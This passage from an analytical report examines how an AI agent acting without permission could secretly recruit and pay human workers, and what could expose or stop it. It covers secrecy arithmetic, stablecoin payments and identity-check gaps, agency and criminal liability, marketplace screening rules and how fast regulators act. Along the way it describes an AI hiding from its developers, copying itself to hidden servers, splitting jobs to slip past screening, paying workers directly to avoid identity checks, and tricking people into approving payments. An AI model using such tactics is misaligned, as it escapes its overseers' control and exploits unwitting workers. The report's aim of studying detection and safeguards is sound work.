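Exposure doesn't always end a plan either. Thousands of reports haven't stopped Russia from recruiting, because the handlers are mostly out of reach in another country. Exposure is a greater risk for an AI hiding from its developers, since they could shut it down after a single convincing report. An AI that had copied itself to servers nobody could find would be more like El Money, and could abandon one group of workers and start again under another name.

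### Workers with nothing to reveal

The arithmetic only counts people who know the plan. Workers who don't know its purpose can't reveal it, however many there are. A human organizer usually needs a few lieutenants who understand the plan, but an AI could use copies of itself instead. If the AI is careful, there might be no people who could betray the plan. Krook compares the AI to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only one who knows the whole plan while everyone else gets instructions as needed.

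Criminals already get useful work from people who don't know its real purpose. ConsumerAffairs' *Employment scams are surging. Here's how to recognize the most common schemes* describes reshipping scams, in which people receive packages at home and send them on. They think they work in logistics, but the packages often contain goods bought with stolen credit cards. Unlike the tapping in a task scam, reshipping is physical labor that the employer needs.

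However, workers who don't know the purpose of their tasks can still leave a visible pattern. Ukraine's Security Service asks people to report any stranger who offers them easy money or wants them to deliver an unknown parcel, buy certain materials or photograph a building. People can report an errand that seems odd without knowing what it is for, and the authorities can compare the reports.

Suppose each photographer has a 0.1% chance of mentioning the strange substation job to the police or in an online forum, and that nobody sees a connection until there are three mentions. With 1,000 photographers, the average is one mention, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. With 10,000, the average is ten and the chance is 99.7%. Hiding the purpose therefore protects a job with 1,000 workers quite well but hardly protects one with 10,000. This assumes someone compares the mentions, which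 is a lot to expect if they are in several languages and on different websites.

The recruiter's own records can also expose it. RUSI describes three saboteurs in Europe who each received about $1,000 in cryptocurrency from the same broker's wallet, so anyone who knew about one payment could have looked for the others. The authorities usually find such wallets only after an arrest. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to check RentAHuman listings for signs such as shared passwords or requests to continue the conversation elsewhere. The rules flagged 52 listings, and only one was a false alarm. But they had already read the listings when they wrote the rules, and they acknowledge that a more careful employer could evade the rules by rewording the job.

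Dividing the work into harmless pieces also has a drawback. A photographer who doesn't know why the pictures matter can't point out that the important equipment is behind the building. An AI directing the job would have to think of such things itself, or ask so many specific questions that the worker began to wonder what the job was for.

These patterns reveal only jobs that look strange. Electricians wiring a data center for a company that an AI secretly controlled would have nothing odd to report.

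## What law, payment systems and platforms can stop

Workers may see nothing to report in an ordinary-looking job, but somebody still has to pay them. Most ways of paying people run through companies that check their customers and can refuse them. A marketplace can also reject a job before anyone does it. Afterward, courts and regulators can punish the person behind the job, if they can find one.

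### Following the money

Suppose an agent acting without permission has sold some tokens and wants to pay 1,000 photographers $5 each.

An AI system can hold the money in a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's permission. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) points out that no bank or government can ordinarily halt a transfer between two blockchain addresses. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, publishes a toolkit that lets AI agents create wallets, send tokens and set up smart contracts.

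The photographers want something they can spend, though. Bitcoin's price changes too much from day to day to make a good wage, so the natural choice is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a fixed amount, usually a dollar. The companies that issue USDC and Tether, two of the major stablecoins, can freeze the tokens at a particular address, so they could block wages paid this way.

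If the agent wants dollars, it needs an account at an exchange or a bank. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules generally require these firms to check who their customers are, watch for suspicious payments and sometimes stop them. An AI has no passport, so it would have to use a person's.

| Who could refuse | What they could do | How much this hinders the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Token issuer | Usually nothing once the token is trading | Hardly at all, since the agent can issue the token itself |
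| Exchange | Reject a customer without documents, or hold a withdrawal | A lot, if the agent needs dollars |
| Stablecoin company | Freeze the tokens at an address | A lot, but only once somebody has connected the address with the agent |
| Marketplace | Remove the job, close the account or withhold the payment | A lot on that site, but the agent can try another |
| Worker's bank | Question or return a payment | Very little, since the worker is a real customer receiving a small sum |

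Identity checks apply only to a firm's own customers, which leaves a large gap. If the agent sends stablecoins straight to the photographers, the exchanges where the photographers cash out will check their identities, which are real, but not the agent's. To spot the agent, an exchange would have to notice that hundreds of customers had received $5 from the same address. The public record of transactions makes this possible, but $5 payments are unlikely to attract much attention.

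Marino and Juels describe other weaknesses. Some exchanges barely enforce the checks or operate where the law doesn't require them, some services obscure where money came from, and people increasingly spend stablecoins without ever exchanging them for dollars. They also acknowledge contrary evidence, including that investigators can often identify people from the public record. Their statement that blockchain accounts can never be frozen is too strong, as their discussion of stablecoins shows.

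Stablecoin rules are getting stricter. The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, puts issuers under the same anti-money-laundering law as banks and requires them to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order. It takes effect no later than January 2027. EU law has required issuers to be authorized since mid-2024. Both laws place duties on the companies that issue or handle tokens, and neither has separate rules for wallets that AI agents control.

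An unauthorized agent may find it much easier to spend its principal's money. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe all have services that let agents buy things for customers whose identity a bank has already checked. That check doesn't confirm that the customer wanted 1,000 photographs. A spending limit would be more useful. With a limit of $200, the agent could pay 40 photographers before it needed approval. Marino and Juels recommend such limits and human approval for unusual payments, but warn that an agent might trick people into approving without thinking.

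Even RentAHuman, the agents' own marketplace, depends mostly on ordinary money. Of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected from the site, 290 listed pay in dollars or euros and only 13 in cryptocurrency. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker, found that the site paid people through cards and bank transfers. An agent can avoid those channels by paying in cryptocurrency, but it would lose applicants who don't have or don't want a crypto wallet.

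### Who is liable when an agent hires someone

*Operational Agency* (2026) explains that current law treats an AI as property, so it has no legal rights or duties of its own. A photographer hired by an AI agent must therefore have a contract with someone else. JURIST lists the possible parties as the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the marketplace.

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of someone else (the principal), only partly settles who must pay the recruits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gave, from ostensible authority, which other people reasonably infer from what the principal said or did. A company that tells its agent to hire 1,000 photographers has to pay them. If the agent hires 1,200 through the company's verified account, the company may have to pay the extra 200, because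 it made the agent look authorized. But if the agent opens an account under an invented name, no company has made it look authorized, and the photographers may have nobody to sue.

Laws in the US and India already recognize contracts made by software. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an order that an agent places within its assigned scope binds the company that deployed it, but no court has ruled on an AI agent's act as such. Principals who want to avoid paying usually argue that the agent was never theirs or that it exceeded its authority. The second argument could be tempting with AI agents, since people often give them a broad goal and let them decide how to reach it.

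That freedom also affects who is liable if someone gets hurt. Courts generally hold an employer responsible for an employee's wrongdoing at work because the employer controls how the work is done, but they generally don't hold a client responsible for an independent contractor's methods. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents and concludes that if an agent chooses a harmful method by itself, liability should fall on the developer or deployer who gave it so much freedom, rather than automatically on the user.

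Criminal law is harder to apply, since most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money," and the agent starts a pyramid scheme. It hires people on the freelance site Fiverr to register a company and organize meetings, and it invents a fringe religion to inspire followers. The user never wanted this, the developer didn't foresee it, and the hired workers may not have known what they were helping to build.

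English courts can convict someone who commits a crime through a person who doesn't know about it. In an old case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, she gave some of it to their child without knowing it was poisoned, and the court convicted him of the child's murder. This doctrine would cover a criminal who used an AI agent to hire unsuspecting workers, but it doesn't help when only the AI planned the crime.

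Krook considers whether each of four parties (the user, the agent, the developer and the worker) is liable in five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected.

This overstates the gap. Five of the nine outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which can't be liable in any scenario, and only one party needs to be guilty for someone to be held responsible for a crime. The gap is clearest in the scenarios where the agent goes beyond its instructions or nobody can identify the user. The worker is then the person most likely to face charges, but an unwitting worker would be innocent.

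Krook proposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for users and workers who take risks that are common knowledge, and for developers whose agents endanger society as a whole. One model is the British law on keeping dangerous animals. Strict liability might make workers more careful about odd jobs, but it could also give a photographer who became suspicious halfway through a job a reason to keep quiet. Reports from workers are one of the few ways to discover such a scheme.

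*Operational Agency* proposes a smaller change, which would leave AI without legal personhood and use evidence about how a system works to trace fault to people. This would probably work well against a careless company but poorly against an agent that nobody can connect to its creator.

None of these rules punishes the AI, though liability gives developers and users a reason to be careful. Krook points out that if a court banned one copy of an agent, a user could open a new chat. Barnett argues that AIs would hire lawfully to avoid the consequences of breaking the law, but at present most of the legal consequences would fall on people. The AI itself would mainly risk losing its accounts or being shut down.

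### What a marketplace can screen out

A marketplace can act much faster than a court because it sees the job before anyone has done it. The seven rules that Mehta and Deshkumar tested on RentAHuman's listings looked only for certain words and numbers:

| What the rule looked for | Listings flagged |
|---|---|
| Places for many workers at low pay | 35 |
| Payment or contact outside the site | 18 |
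| Requests to create accounts | 8 |
| Requests to follow people on social media | 5 |
| Shared passwords or logins | 4 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 |
| Help with login codes | 1 |

The figures add up to 73 because some of the 52 flagged listings broke more than one rule. A program could run these checks in a fraction of a second at almost no cost.

An employer could also avoid these rules easily by changing the wording, keeping all messages on the site and splitting a big job into small ones. Splitting jobs would matter most. The other six rules raised only 38 flags in total, so at least 14 of the 52 listings broke only the rule about many workers at low pay. A job for 1,000 photographers could become 50 jobs for 20 photographers each, and no single listing would look unusual. To notice the pattern, the site would have to compare jobs across accounts.

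In February 2026 RentAHuman didn't seem to be doing even the simple checks. Listings that asked for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for as long as the employer wanted. Yet the site could turn people away. When JURIST's contributor registered from Iran, he got a message saying that its jobs weren't available in his country. He argues that such blanket filters often block far more than sanctions law requires, and that they exclude the people who would benefit most from the income.

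Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend limiting how fast one account can post and requiring a person to approve large or risky jobs. Ordinary bot defenses wouldn't help, because the site invites software to post.

### Laws on tokens and pyramid schemes

A recruiter that sells tokens to fund wages may be selling securities. Under a 1946 US Supreme Court test, people are buying a security if they invest money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. If an AI promised buyers that its work would push up the token's price, the sale would probably meet that test, and the AI would have to register it or qualify for an exemption. But in February 2025 SEC staff took the view that a typical memecoin isn't a security, because buyers are speculating on its popularity rather than relying on anyone's work. Even if a token isn't a security, lying to its buyers could still be fraud.

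Under the FTC's definition in the Koscot case, a scheme that rewards recruiting is a pyramid scheme only if people also pay to take part. The MIT team's balloon contest was not a pyramid scheme by this definition because joining was free. An AI could therefore lawfully pay for referrals if it had its own money and wanted real work done. It couldn't lawfully pay earlier recruits out of later recruits' joining fees, which is what an AI without money would need to do.

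### Laws on managing workers with software

The European Union's Platform Work Directive is the most detailed of the new laws on app-managed work. It presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human may decide to suspend or fire someone. The article also cites a survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

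The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This could prohibit some of an AI recruiter's most useful tactics, such as identifying discouraged participants and sending each a suitable success story.

Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the December 2, 2026, deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that unions feared some governments would use the new legislation to weaken existing protections. Late governments can face fines, but until they act, many platform workers will have to rely on older laws.

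A global treaty is even further from taking effect. The ILO adopted its first convention on platform work on June 12, 2026, by a vote of 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) binds only the countries that ratify it and comes into force a year after two have done so, which made mid-2027 the earliest possible date. Workers could request a written explanation of important automated decisions against them and would get a review if a platform withheld their pay or closed their account.

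The convention defines a platform as a company or, in some countries, an individual. An AI that ran its own gig app with no company behind it would be neither, so a government would have to find a person or company to hold responsible. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, adds that the negotiating record supports excluding simple job boards. RentAHuman would probably count as a platform because it handles matching and payment, but a site that only displays ads would not.

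In 2025 California's governor vetoed a "No Robo Bosses" bill that would have required notice of automated management and stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. Since January 2026 Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline.

None of these rules requires an employer to disclose that it is an AI. Under the ILO convention, a photographer would learn that software checks the pictures, but not that software requested them. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure. Since August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Luna, the agent that interviewed shop workers in San Francisco without telling them it was an AI, would probably have had to tell them if the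 interviews had taken place in Paris. RentAHuman's "human" labels are unreliable, and Mehta and Deshkumar want the site to correct them.

### How quickly authorities act

Large token schemes have often run for years before authorities charged anyone. OneCoin, a fake cryptocurrency sold through multi-level marketing, began in 2014. US prosecutors announced charges against its leaders in March 2019. By then, OneCoin had taken about $4 billion from more than three million people. Forsage had been running for two and a half years when the SEC brought charges, and its recruitment had peaked within seven months.

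A regulator can be quicker. BitConnect began taking investors' money in early 2017, promising high returns from a trading program. Texas ordered it to stop in January 2018, and BitConnect closed the program less than two weeks later. By then investors had put in about $2.4 billion, according to US prosecutors, who didn't charge the founder until 2022.

The typical delay may be shorter, because these are some of the worst cases and schemes that regulators stop in their first month don't become famous. All three had human leaders or promoters whom prosecutors could name. An AI acting alone would be harder to charge, though its tokens and accounts might be just as easy to freeze.

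Labor regulators aren't much faster. In 2016, researchers were already describing how Uber's software cut off drivers. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined the company €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

Judging by the balloon contest, an agent might get its 1,000 photographs within a day or two. No regulator could intervene in that time, so only the marketplace and the payment companies could stop such a short job, and they would need a reason to suspect it.

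Building a data center takes long enough for officials to act, and it involves more of them because the builder needs permits, a grid connection and wiring inspections. An AI could meet these requirements through a properly registered company, but in most countries the company would need human directors, who would have to sign on its behalf.
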